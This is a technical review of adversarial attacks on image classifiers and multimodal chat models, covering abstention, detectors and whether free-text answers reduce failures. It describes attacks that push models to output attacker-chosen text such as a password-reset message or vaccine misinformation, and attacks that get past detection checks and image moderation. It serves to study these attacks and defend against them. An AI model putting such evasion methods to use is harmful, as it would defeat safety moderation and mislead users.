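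OpenMax catches only some errors on perturbed images. It rejected a hammerhead photograph that had been altered to be classified as "scuba diver". Bendale and Boult concede that it would miss one altered to be classified as "great white shark", because the two sharks produce such similar logits. They left perturbed images out of their experiments because the result would depend on which pairs of classes they chose. OpenMax therefore works best on errors that confuse dissimilar classes, which can't be explained by the large number of similar labels.

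### How to count a declined picture

Suppose an attacker alters 1,000 photographs, and the classifier labels 400 correctly, declines 350 and gets 250 wrong. Its score depends on how the test treats the 350:

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Declining counts as a failure | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Only answered pictures count | 400 / 650 | 61.5% |
| Declining counts as a success | 750 / 1,000 | 75% |

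These scores don't show how many errors the option to decline prevented. If the classifier had been forced to label the 350 images it declined, it might have got all of them right or none of them, so its accuracy without the option could be anything from 40% to 75%. Finding out would require a second run with the option removed.

The third rule also gives 100% to a classifier that declines everything, so a fair score has to penalize declining good pictures. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, counts a photograph as a success only if the classifier labels the original correctly and either declines or correctly labels every altered version within the budget, so a classifier that declines everything scores zero. Suppose that on the 1,000 original photographs the same classifier gets 820 right, declines 130 and gets 50 wrong. The 50 wrong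 originals are already among the 250 errors, because an attacker can leave them unchanged. But anywhere from none to all of the 130 declined originals may be among the 750 apparent successes, so the score lies between 62% and 75%.

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, report two error rates and combine them with a weight λ:

$$R = R_{\text{nat}} + \lambda R_{\text{adv}}$$

R_nat is the share of unaltered pictures that the classifier mislabels or declines, which is 18% in the example. R_adv is the share of pictures for which an attacker can get the classifier to give a wrong label rather than decline, which is 25%. A large λ suits a system where a wrong answer is dangerous and a declined picture just goes to a person to check.

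Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, prove that if a two-class classifier keeps its labels fixed but declines in a larger region of possible inputs, its error rate rises on unaltered pictures and falls on attacked ones, however the region is chosen. Any unaltered pictures in the added region that it used to label correctly now count as errors, and any attacked pictures there that it used to mislabel no longer do.

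This is close to true by definition, and it assumes that both unaltered and attacked pictures occur in the added region. Hardly any real photograph resembles a black canvas with a few hundred coloured dots, so a classifier that declines such canvases should decline almost no real photographs, but one that declines pictures very close to real photographs should decline many real ones too.

### Adding a class for fooling images

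Nguyen and colleagues evolved patterns that fooled a network, added them to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network on that data, and then tried to evolve patterns that fooled the new network.

Training on fooling images failed for handwritten digits. The researchers started with 6,000 fooling images and added 1,000 in each round until they had attacked 15 networks. By then, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. The fourth network's median confidence in newly evolved patterns dipped to 72.52%, but the last network's was 99.15%.

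Training with an added class of fooling images worked much better on ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues added 9,000 such images, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, and the classifier's median confidence on new patterns fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. Training did not prevent fooling when the fooling class was the size of an ordinary one. They suspect that the patterns are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

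The ImageNet network had partly learned to recognise the style of the pattern generator. The researchers gave it 70 recognisable pictures that people had bred on a website using the same kind of generator, and it assigned 45 of them to the fooling class. A person would name an object in those pictures, so declining to label them was at best a debatable success. The result is also weak evidence about static or scattered dots, which look nothing like the patterns.

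Gupta and colleagues ran a similar test on newer networks and with more types of search. They added a 1,001st class, trained it on 10,000 fooling images, and held back 2,000 more for validation. These are the median confidences before and after retraining:

| Network | Search | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Patterns | 90.81% | 83.97% |
| | Static | 99.91% | 99.72% |
| | SPOOF | 96.85% | 97.24% |
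| ResNet-50 | Patterns | 51.62% | 60.05% |
| | Static | 79.51% | 2.60% |
| | SPOOF | 98.02% | 99.72% |
| ViT-B/16 | Patterns | 79.48% | 75.42% |
| | Static | 99.49% | 99.95% |
| | SPOOF | 99.61% | 99.99% |

SPOOF, the search that adds dots to a black canvas, had 150,000 queries per class after retraining, compared with 50,000 before, so the SPOOF rows don't show that retraining made the networks easier to fool. Gupta and colleagues gave it more queries because the confidence it reached was still rising at 50,000, and they describe retraining as delaying the attack. As before, the medians make the attack look more successful than the means do on two of the networks, where the mean confidence after retraining was 78.42% (AlexNet) and 82.47% (ResNet-50).

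The option to decline clearly worked only against static on ResNet-50, and even there the search still counted as successful for 35.4% of the classes. The same network gave SPOOF's canvases a median confidence of 99.72%, so learning to reject static evidently didn't teach it to reject another kind of meaningless picture.

These networks had a label for meaningless pictures and had trained on thousands of examples, yet they still called new ones "safety pin" with near certainty. This is evidence against the view that networks are fooled only because they lack such a label.

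But it is a weak test of what a network could learn, because Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. That layer takes weighted sums of features from earlier layers, which had learned only to separate the original 1,000 classes. If a dotted canvas and a real safety pin produce similar features, retraining the last layer won't separate them.

Results for AlexNet allow a rough comparison. When Nguyen and colleagues trained an entire new network with a fooling class of about the same size, the median confidence of patterns fell by 76 points. When Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer, it fell by 7. The two studies differ in other ways, but the frozen layers probably explain much of the gap. Hein and colleagues' success with attacked noise also suggests that training the whole network can be far more effective. Running SPOOF on a network trained that way would be a much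 better test than the one in the table.

### A contest without forced choice

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) proposed a contest that would remove most of the objections to the usual tests. A classifier had to answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". An attacker had full access to the classifier's code and weights and could submit any picture, however different from a real photograph.

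An attack succeeded only if every human judge agreed that the picture was clearly a bird, say, and the classifier answered "bicycle". Abstaining on an attacker's picture cost nothing, even if the picture was an obvious bird. To keep classifiers from abstaining on everything, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary photographs. (An appendix words this more strictly: a classifier could abstain on up to a fifth of the set but had to get the rest right.)

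Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited anyone to enter a contest in which a single confident error would defeat a classifier. Half of the prize money was for the first classifier to go undefeated for 90 days, and the other half was for attackers.

There were only two classes, and they did not look alike, so errors could not be explained by a long list of similar labels. Requiring the judges to be unanimous also excluded pictures whose true label the attack had changed. However, the rules also excluded fooling images, since no panel would agree that a pattern of dots was clearly a bird. A classifier that confidently labeled every such image a bicycle could still have won.

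Before the contest proper, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks. One made small changes to pixel values, one moved and rotated the picture, and one looked for a nearby picture with a different label. The project's page, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists accuracy at 80% coverage, which means that a fifth of the pictures could go unanswered:

| Classifier | Unaltered | Moved and rotated | Small pixel changes | Nearby wrong label |
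|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet, trained on ImageNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| Undefended ResNet, trained on birds and bicycles | 98.8% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Entry of January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Entry of December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, an ordinary network with some freedom to decline scored 1.6%, while guessing between the two classes would score 50%. That result is hard to reconcile with the view that the test causes most of the failure on perturbed images. The last two rows show that a better model can answer correctly under the same rules.

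A perfect score on the warm-up is weak evidence of robustness. Brown and colleagues expected some entries to do well on its three attacks but fail on others, so they planned a second phase in which attackers could adapt.

That phase seems never to have started, so the best-designed test of abstention has no result. The last status note on the project's page, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, is from April 2020, when the organisers were checking the December entry and preparing to launch the full contest. In December 2025, Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page still listed September 2020 as the date of the last change to the code.

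### Classifiers trained to decline

Laidlaw and Feizi measured the benefits and drawbacks of abstention on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value. They first had an adversarially trained network decline any picture within a distance γ of a boundary between classes. Attacked pictures have often only just crossed a boundary, so this rule should catch many of them.

Its effect on both error rates follows from a short argument. Let m be a picture's distance from the nearest boundary, counted as positive if the network labels the picture correctly and negative if not. Let F(t) be the share of unaltered pictures with m below t. The classifier mislabels or declines an unaltered picture whenever m is at most γ. An attack of size ε can lower m by at most ε, and it has to bring m below −γ to get a wrong label past the rule. So

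$$R_{\text{nat}} = F(\gamma), \qquad R_{\text{adv}} \le F(\varepsilon - \gamma)$$

With γ = 0 the classifier cannot decline, and its ordinary error rate is F(0) while its error rate under attack is at most F(ε). With γ = ε the values F(0) and F(ε) are swapped.

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained networks with a built-in abstain class. If p_y is the probability of the correct label and p_a that of abstaining, one of their losses on an attacked picture was −log(p_y + p_a), which is low if the network does either. They call this method CARL. The table shows the simple rule and some of the CARL networks:

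| Classifier | Unaltered: right | Unaltered: declined | Unaltered: wrong | Attack succeeds | Pure noise declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened, no option to decline | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% | 0% |
| Declines within 4/255 of a boundary | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% | 94.0% |
| Declines within 8/255 of a boundary | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 100% |
| CARL, least cautious | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% | 0% |
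| CARL, more cautious | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% | 99.9% |
| CARL, very cautious | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% | 100% |

The first and third rows show the predicted trade-off. The error on unaltered pictures rose from 22.9% to 50.3%, close to the original error under attack, while successful attacks fell from 50.9% to 11.7%.

Abstention worked here in that attackers caused far fewer wrong answers, and it was better than declining at random. The strictest version of the rule declined 47.7% of unaltered pictures. The network would have mislabelled about 20 percentage points of these and labelled the other 27 correctly. Few users would accept a classifier that answers only about half the time.

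The CARL networks did only slightly better than the simple rule at similar levels of caution. But they take far less computation to run, because the rule requires an attack on every incoming picture to check whether a boundary is near.

Better models have since reduced the success rate of attacks more than abstention did in these tests. The most robust CIFAR-10 network listed in 2026 cannot decline, and attacks within the same budget succeed on about 25% of pictures. The 2019 networks had to decline almost a third of unaltered pictures to lower that rate to 28% or 29%.

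The last column gives more support to the view that fooling images work because classifiers cannot decline them. The cautious CARL networks declined nearly all pictures of pure noise, although their abstain class was trained only on attacked photographs. However, this noise had not been attacked, and Laidlaw and Feizi did not report results on attacked noise, a harder test that one of Hein and colleagues' networks failed.

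### Checks that an attacker knows about

Many proposed checks fail once someone attacks them directly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten methods for detecting perturbed images. They concluded that the differences thought to separate attacked images from natural ones were not inherent to attacks. Many of the methods failed even against an attacker who didn't know about them.

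*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) is a recent case that also includes people who could decline to answer. Its attack reverses the usual aim. It changes a photograph by at least a set amount, so that people find it hard to recognise but the network still labels it correctly. The largest changes to CIFAR-10 pictures had a Euclidean length of 16, typically about 74 of the 255 brightness levels per colour value.

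Five people labelled such pictures and could answer "cannot tell":

| Size of change | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| People right | 85% | 88% | 63% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| People answered "cannot tell" | 7% | 0% | 11% | 37% | 78% | 83% |
| Human judgements | 40 | 17 | 19 | 19 | 23 | 12 |

The 83% is ten judgements out of 12. From sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 52% to 98%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the judgements came from only five people. Borji calls the study a pilot. The study shows that people often decline when a picture is mostly noise, as one would expect, but it is too small to measure how often.

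The network's confidence stayed near 100% throughout. A second, independent network, VGG-11, still labelled 48.5% of the most altered pictures correctly, compared with only 14.5% of pictures with the same amount of random noise. The altered pictures therefore contained some evidence of their class, which networks could use and people apparently could not. But the first network's confidence was probably too high, since VGG-11 was wrong about half the time.

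Borji then tested whether standard checks would have made the network decline. Each check had a threshold that would reject 5% of ordinary pictures:

| Pictures | Rejected by confidence threshold | Rejected by distance check |
|---|---|---|
| Photographed house numbers | 53% | 70% |
| Ordinary attacks with small changes | 0% | 98% |
| Large changes that keep the label | 0% | 100% |
| The same, when the attack allows for the distance check | 0–7% | 0% |

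The confidence threshold caught about half of the house numbers, which nobody had optimised, but none of the attacked pictures in the second and third rows. It was almost certain to miss the large changes because the attack worked by raising the network's confidence in the label. The energy score, Liu and colleagues' alternative to softmax confidence, also caught none of them. So a score that uses the overall level softmax discards can separate some natural pictures but not stop an attack.

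The distance check looked perfect until Borji changed the attack to account for it, adding the Mahalanobis distance, with a small weight, to the quantity that the attack minimises. The check then caught nothing, while the attack kept the label in at least 99% of cases and changed the pictures as much as before. The same pictures also got past a second distance check fitted to separate data, so an attacker doesn't need to know the check's exact settings.

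These results are for ResNet-18. On a small vision transformer, the distance check caught only 43–50% of the pictures, even when the attack wasn't designed to evade it. Adversarial training didn't help either. A network trained this way kept its label on all of the most altered pictures.

### Why detecting an attack is nearly as hard as resisting it

Tramèr proves that if a detector is robust to changes of size ε, one can use it to build a classifier that never declines and is equally robust to changes of size ε/2.

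The constructed classifier first runs the detector on the picture. If the detector gives a label, the classifier returns it. If the detector declines, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of the original until it finds one that the detector does label, and returns that label.

To see why this works, let x be an original photograph on which the detector is robust, and let x̂ be a version that an attacker has changed by at most ε/2. Any picture the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. The detector never gives a wrong label that close to x, so any label the search returns is correct. The search always finds a picture, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels it correctly.

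This classifier is far too slow to run in practice because it must search every nearby picture. Tramèr argues that this should not make the result much less surprising. As far as anyone knows, robust classifiers are limited mainly by a shortage of training data, and the construction needs no extra data. Anyone who claims to have built a very good detector is therefore also claiming to have solved most of the much-studied problem of robust classification.

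Tramèr used this to check 14 published detectors, and 12 implied a classifier far more robust than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector had a reported accuracy of 75% under changes of straight-line length 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% accuracy at length 1.45, where the best known network scored 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, and other researchers later broke several of them.

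The proof also works in reverse. One can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by declining any picture that has a differently labelled picture within ε/2. This is Laidlaw and Feizi's rule with γ = ε/2, and it declines some good pictures for the same reason. Methods with mathematical guarantees fit the pattern closely. The best certified detector scored 37% at 8/255, and the best certified classifier scored 39% at 4/255.

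Tramèr's figures allow a rough estimate of how much forced choice adds to the failures on perturbed images. One hardened CIFAR-10 network scored 79% at 4/255 and 85% at 2/255, so with an ideal rule for declining it could score 85% at 4/255. Declining would remove about 6 of the 21 points of failure, and the rest would need a better model. The figures are from 2021 and cover one network. A different detector might do better than this construction, but one that did much better would imply a classifier that nobody had built.

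The theorem doesn't apply to fooling images, because it requires a nearby original photograph whose label the search can recover, and a dotted canvas has none. Even if a detector rejected every such canvas, that wouldn't show how well a classifier resists small changes to photographs. So the failure of Gupta and colleagues' retrained networks isn't evidence of a general limit, and a network that reliably declines such canvases may be much easier to build than one that reliably declines the altered panda.

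## Whether the failures remain when models answer in free text

Vision-language models learn from pictures together with text. Some of them have no label set, so they allow a more direct test of the forced-choice explanation. CLIP-style models still face a forced choice because they rank captions that someone supplies, but chat models such as GPT-4o write their answers, so they can name an object that is on no list or reply "I cannot tell".

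A chat model writes one word fragment at a time. At each step it applies softmax to a fixed vocabulary, and the probability of a whole answer y for a picture x is the product over the steps:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x)$$

Here y_l is one fragment and y_{<l} is everything before it. The model still applies softmax to a fixed list, but the fragments in that list can spell out almost any answer, including a refusal. If forced choice caused most of the failures on perturbed images, chat models should fail on them much less often.

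### Attacks that use the model's weights

Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, ran an early test on OpenFlamingo, an open model that writes captions and answers questions about pictures. They used projected gradient descent as on a classifier, but the loss was the negative logarithm of the probability above. Raising it for the correct caption gives an untargeted attack, and lowering it for a sentence of the attacker's choice gives a targeted one. The results without example pictures in the prompt were:

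| Measure | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption score | 84.0 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| Correct answers, general-knowledge questions | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| Correct answers, VizWiz questions | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Output contains "Please reset your password" | | 51.7% | 100% |
| Output contains "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | | 4.0% | 83.8% |

The caption score measures overlap with human-written captions. Human captions shuffled among the photographs score about 3. The model's captions at 4/255 scored lower, so they fitted their pictures worse than captions written for other pictures.

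The model could have declined to answer but apparently seldom did. In VizWiz, the ten reference answers often include "unanswerable", so a model that fell back on that answer would have kept part of its score.

Free text also gives an attacker more outputs to target. No attack can make an ImageNet classifier output an instruction to reset a password, because that isn't one of its labels. The longer sentence was harder to produce, partly because the probabilities of the words multiply. If each word had a probability of 90%, the probability of getting every word right would be 66% for four words and 43% for eight.

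OpenFlamingo processes images with CLIP's image encoder, so a change that distorts the encoder's output affects the language model whatever form the answer takes. An example in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) fits this explanation. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, an attack at 8/255 made the model LLaVA describe a baseball player as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. With some adversarially trained encoders, the caption still described a baseball player. The answer format was the same in both cases, so it doesn't explain the difference, though one picture can't show how often changing the encoder helps.

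### Attacks on commercial models

The companies behind the best-known chat models keep the weights private, so attackers use several open encoders as substitutes. They search within the budget for a change that makes these encoders represent a photograph similarly to a chosen target picture. They then send the altered photograph to the commercial model, hoping it will describe the target.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, built such an attack, O-Attack, from three CLIP models. It matches the target in several late layers instead of only the last one, and it penalises changes that work on one encoder but not on the others. At 16/255, its success rate averaged 77.1% across ten commercial models, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1.

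That budget is four times the usual ImageNet limit, and the success rate depends heavily on it. The table also includes FRA-Attack, from *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which was tested on 100 image pairs. Neither attack used the target model's weights.

| Attack | Models averaged | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
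|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRA-Attack | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 28.3% | | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| O-Attack | Six commercial models | | 47.7% | 67.3% | 81.4% | |

At the usual ImageNet budget, FRA-Attack almost always failed. The models can't be credited with a robust accuracy of 96%, though, because the standard test gives the attacker full access to the weights and counts any error, while FRA-Attack had no access to them and had to produce one particular wrong description. Schlarmann and Hein's targeted attack succeeded every time at 4/255 with the short sentence, but on a much older and smaller model.

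Changes at 16/255 are sometimes visible too. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people judged about 30% of the pictures attacked at this limit to be altered.

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) first covered parts of a picture and used a chat model's replies to find the regions where a change would matter most. Their attack's best success rates on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 93% without querying the target model beforehand and 97% with queries. They report a signal-to-noise ratio above 30 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of at most about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

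Newer models haven't clearly been safer. Another attack without weights, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded on 69.2% of pictures with Claude 4.6 and 76.5% with Claude 4.7. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help either. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 was 64% without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort. (All of these models have since had successors.)

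Nie and colleagues also asked six commercial models specific questions about attacked photographs, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%. The questions have reference answers, so the result doesn't depend on how closely a description resembles the attacker's target.

In the models' defence, Nie and colleagues observed that their changes form faint outlines of the target object, so a model that mentions the target may be reporting something that is really in the picture. But a fair description would put the main scene first and the outline second, if at all. Veerabadran and colleagues found that such signals also influence people slightly, but don't override what the photograph shows.

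### The same model with and without a list

Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, gave chat models ordinary ImageNet photographs and varied how they could answer. In the multiple-choice versions, the three wrong options (distractors) were either random classes or classes that a strong classifier tends to confuse with the right one. In other versions, the model saw all 1,000 class names or no list at all. Accuracy against the original ImageNet labels was:

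| Model | 4 options, random distractors | 4 options, hard distractors | All 1,000 classes | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 90.7% | 75.4% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 99.3% | 85.8% | 63.9% | 68.7% |
| InternVL3.5 | 99.6% | 83.7% | 64.1% | 59.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 99.3% | 79.9% | 43.4% | 62.0% |

The multiple-choice columns come from a sample of 625 photographs and the other columns from 31,250, but accuracy with the full list was nearly the same on both sets.

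GPT-4o thus gets almost every image right or a quarter of them wrong, depending on the alternatives. Guessing explains little of the difference. If GPT-4o picked at random whenever it couldn't identify an image, its 90.7% with hard distractors would mean that it identified 87.5% of the images, still 12 points above its score with the full list. Dujmović and colleagues found the same pattern in people, who agreed with AlexNet far more often when the alternatives were random.

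Removing the list helped Qwen3-VL and LLaVA-OneVision and hurt the other two models. LLaVA-OneVision gained the most, partly because when it had the list, 26.8% of its answers were not on it and were counted as wrong.

For the "free answer" column, however, Kisel and colleagues used a text encoder to match each answer to the nearest of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. Their instructions allowed a model that couldn't identify the object to give a description such as "blurry human silhouette", but the scoring still forced that description into one of the classes.

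This matching adds its own errors. On the same written answers, GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 63.9% to 70.9% and Qwen3-VL's from 57.7% to 68.7%, depending on the encoder and the wording around the names. For both models, this variation is larger than the effect of removing the list. Earlier studies looked for the exact class name in the answer and concluded that free answers were always worse. Kisel and colleagues attribute that conclusion to the matching method.

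A reasonable answer can also have no good match among ImageNet's classes. GPT-4o called one bird a "seagull", which isn't one of them. The corrected labels for the photograph were "albatross" and "mountain".

### Judging free answers

Most attack studies use a language model as the judge instead. For each attacked picture, Nie and colleagues had each commercial model describe the picture and the attacker's target. A judge then scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a successful attack. This threshold accepts loose matches, and the average score across the ten commercial models was only 0.648.

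The judge doesn't seem to score unrelated descriptions as matches often, though. Two older attacks, scored the same way, succeeded on average only 2.1% and 0.6% of the time on those models, and these rates would have been much higher if it did. The choice of threshold affects the exact percentage, but can't plausibly explain the gap between 2% and 77%.

Another problem is that an attacked picture may no longer support the original answer. *DecisionRobust* (Lan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied models that choose among stated options, and counted a failure as valid only if two outside language models could still recover the right answer from the altered input. For text edits, this check cut the attacks' success rate from 69.7% to 36.6% on the model used to build them. It also lowered the measured success rate of ordinary image damage, such as blur and noise, on every dataset and model.

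These checks can also remove real failures. If an attack fools both the tested model and a checking model, the check discards it even when a person would easily recognize the picture. This could remove the most effective of the attacks designed to transfer between models. A human check avoids this problem but costs more.

Lan and colleagues also found that optimised image changes limited to 8/255 transferred weakly to many of their target models, although O-Attack succeeded nearly half the time at the same limit. The models, tasks and attacks all differed, so the weaker result may come from a weaker attack and is poor evidence that choosing from a list makes a model safer.

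### Questions selected because a model failed

Free-text models also make mistakes on pictures that nobody has attacked. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted only if all 16 answers were right (four tries at each variant). Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers.

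Kelly and colleagues kept an opening question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They selected the variants similarly, with seven models, so these figures are not failure rates for easy questions in general.

The effect of such a filter depends on how errors are spread. Suppose five models answer 1,000 easy questions four times each, and 1% of all answers are wrong. If the errors fall at random, about 182 questions will have at least one error and pass the filter. On a new run, the models will again get only about 1% of these wrong. But if all the errors fall on the same ten questions, only those ten will pass, and the models will fail them every time. Models with a 1% error rate overall can therefore have an error rate anywhere from about 1% to 100% on the selected questions.

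Some of the real errors were concentrated in one variant from a group about spatial relations. Fifteen of the 18 models failed it, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the group's other three variants together had only 11 failures. The filter therefore probably made the failure rate much higher than it would be on similar unselected questions. Sixteen of the 18 models were released after the questions were collected, so their errors didn't affect which questions entered the pool, but they may share weaknesses with the older models.

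A second filter also favoured people, because Kelly and colleagues kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its opening question. This filter and a quality check raised human accuracy on the opening questions from 80.3% to 90.8%. The first filter had selected questions that models missed. Despite both filters, the best models' single-try accuracy was higher than the human figure.

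People did best on visual questions and worst on mathematical and algorithmic ones, while the models did the reverse. This difference is more informative than the totals because it supports the view that the models process pictures differently from people, and a label list could not have caused it.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) proposes a cleaner design, in which researchers ignore model performance when establishing that people can solve a question. By contrast, the stress test by Sivakumar and colleagues has the same selection problem with free answers as with labels. When they used Gemma-4 12B, a vision-language model, instead of ResNet-50 to select the hardest pictures, accuracy on open-ended questions fell by about 23% across other models, so the pictures weren't hard only for Gemma.

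Grading was a smaller concern in *Humanity's First Exam*. A language model marked the answers, and a second model judged that only 3% of those marked wrong might be acceptable. This check covered only the answers marked wrong, so it can't show how many wrong answers were marked right.

### Whether chat models decline when they can

Letting a model write "I cannot tell" helps only if it does so when it would otherwise be wrong. In *Humanity's First Exam*, only 4% of the wrong responses were refusals to give a definite answer. The questions did have answers, so a correct answer would have been best, but declining would have been better than a confident mistake. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* describes a case in which GPT-o3 noticed something "glitchy" in an attacked picture and examined it more closely, but still gave an answer close to the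 attacker's target.

Some tests still restrict models that can answer in free text to a fixed list of labels. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) prompted GPT-4o and two other models to choose one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, guess if uncertain, and "Never apologise or mention uncertainty". Failures under that prompt are open to the same objection as a classifier's failures.

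Kisel and colleagues included 1,345 photographs that showed nothing on ImageNet's list, but didn't offer "none of these" as an option. Although GPT-4o was instructed to use only the list, it gave an answer from outside the list for 16.4% of these photographs, compared with 5.3% of all photographs. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 24.2% and 10.5%. The models therefore had some ability to detect that no label fitted, and the instructions probably suppressed part of it.

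GPT-4o rarely refused outright, replying "I don't know" or something similar to about 105 of 31,250 photographs. Even if all 105 had been photographs with no valid label, it would have declined fewer than 8% of the photographs of that kind. The scoring also counted any answer to these photographs as correct, so declining could not raise a model's reported accuracy and guessing could not lower it. A much better test would add "none of these" to the list and score it.

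### What removing the list leaves unexplained

Most of the failure on perturbed images remains when models answer without a fixed set of labels. Changes small enough that people usually still see the original scene led free-text models to describe the wrong one. Classifiers' lack of an option to decline and their many dog-breed labels can't explain these errors. It is much less certain whether free-text models are more robust than ordinary classifiers, and by how much.

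Comparing a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with GPT-5.4 doesn't isolate the effect of free-text answers, because the models also differ in size, training data and design, and the attacker usually has different access to each. Any of these differences, including the answer format, could explain a lower attack success rate on GPT-5.4. Even if the rates are similar, free text could still help while another difference cancels out the benefit.

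Comparing formats within one model avoids most of this. Nie and colleagues come close with an image moderation test, in which the model decides whether a picture contains a given kind of unsafe content. O-Attack cut the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 was therefore easy to fool both when it chose between two answers and when it described a picture freely. But the pictures and the measures of success differed, so we can't tell from these two results which format is safer. A proper test would give one model the same attacked photographs with an open-ended question, with the full list, and with the full list plus "none of these".

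Whether fooling images also work on models that answer in free text remains an open question, because all these attacks start from a real picture. A chat model shown one of Gupta and colleagues' canvases might answer "coloured dots on a black background", which would strongly support the critics of forced choice. If it answered "a safety pin", the lack of an option to decline could not explain the failure. The canvases would have to be optimised against the chat model or its encoder, since those that Gupta, Pandya and colleagues made for one version of CLIP rarely worked on others.
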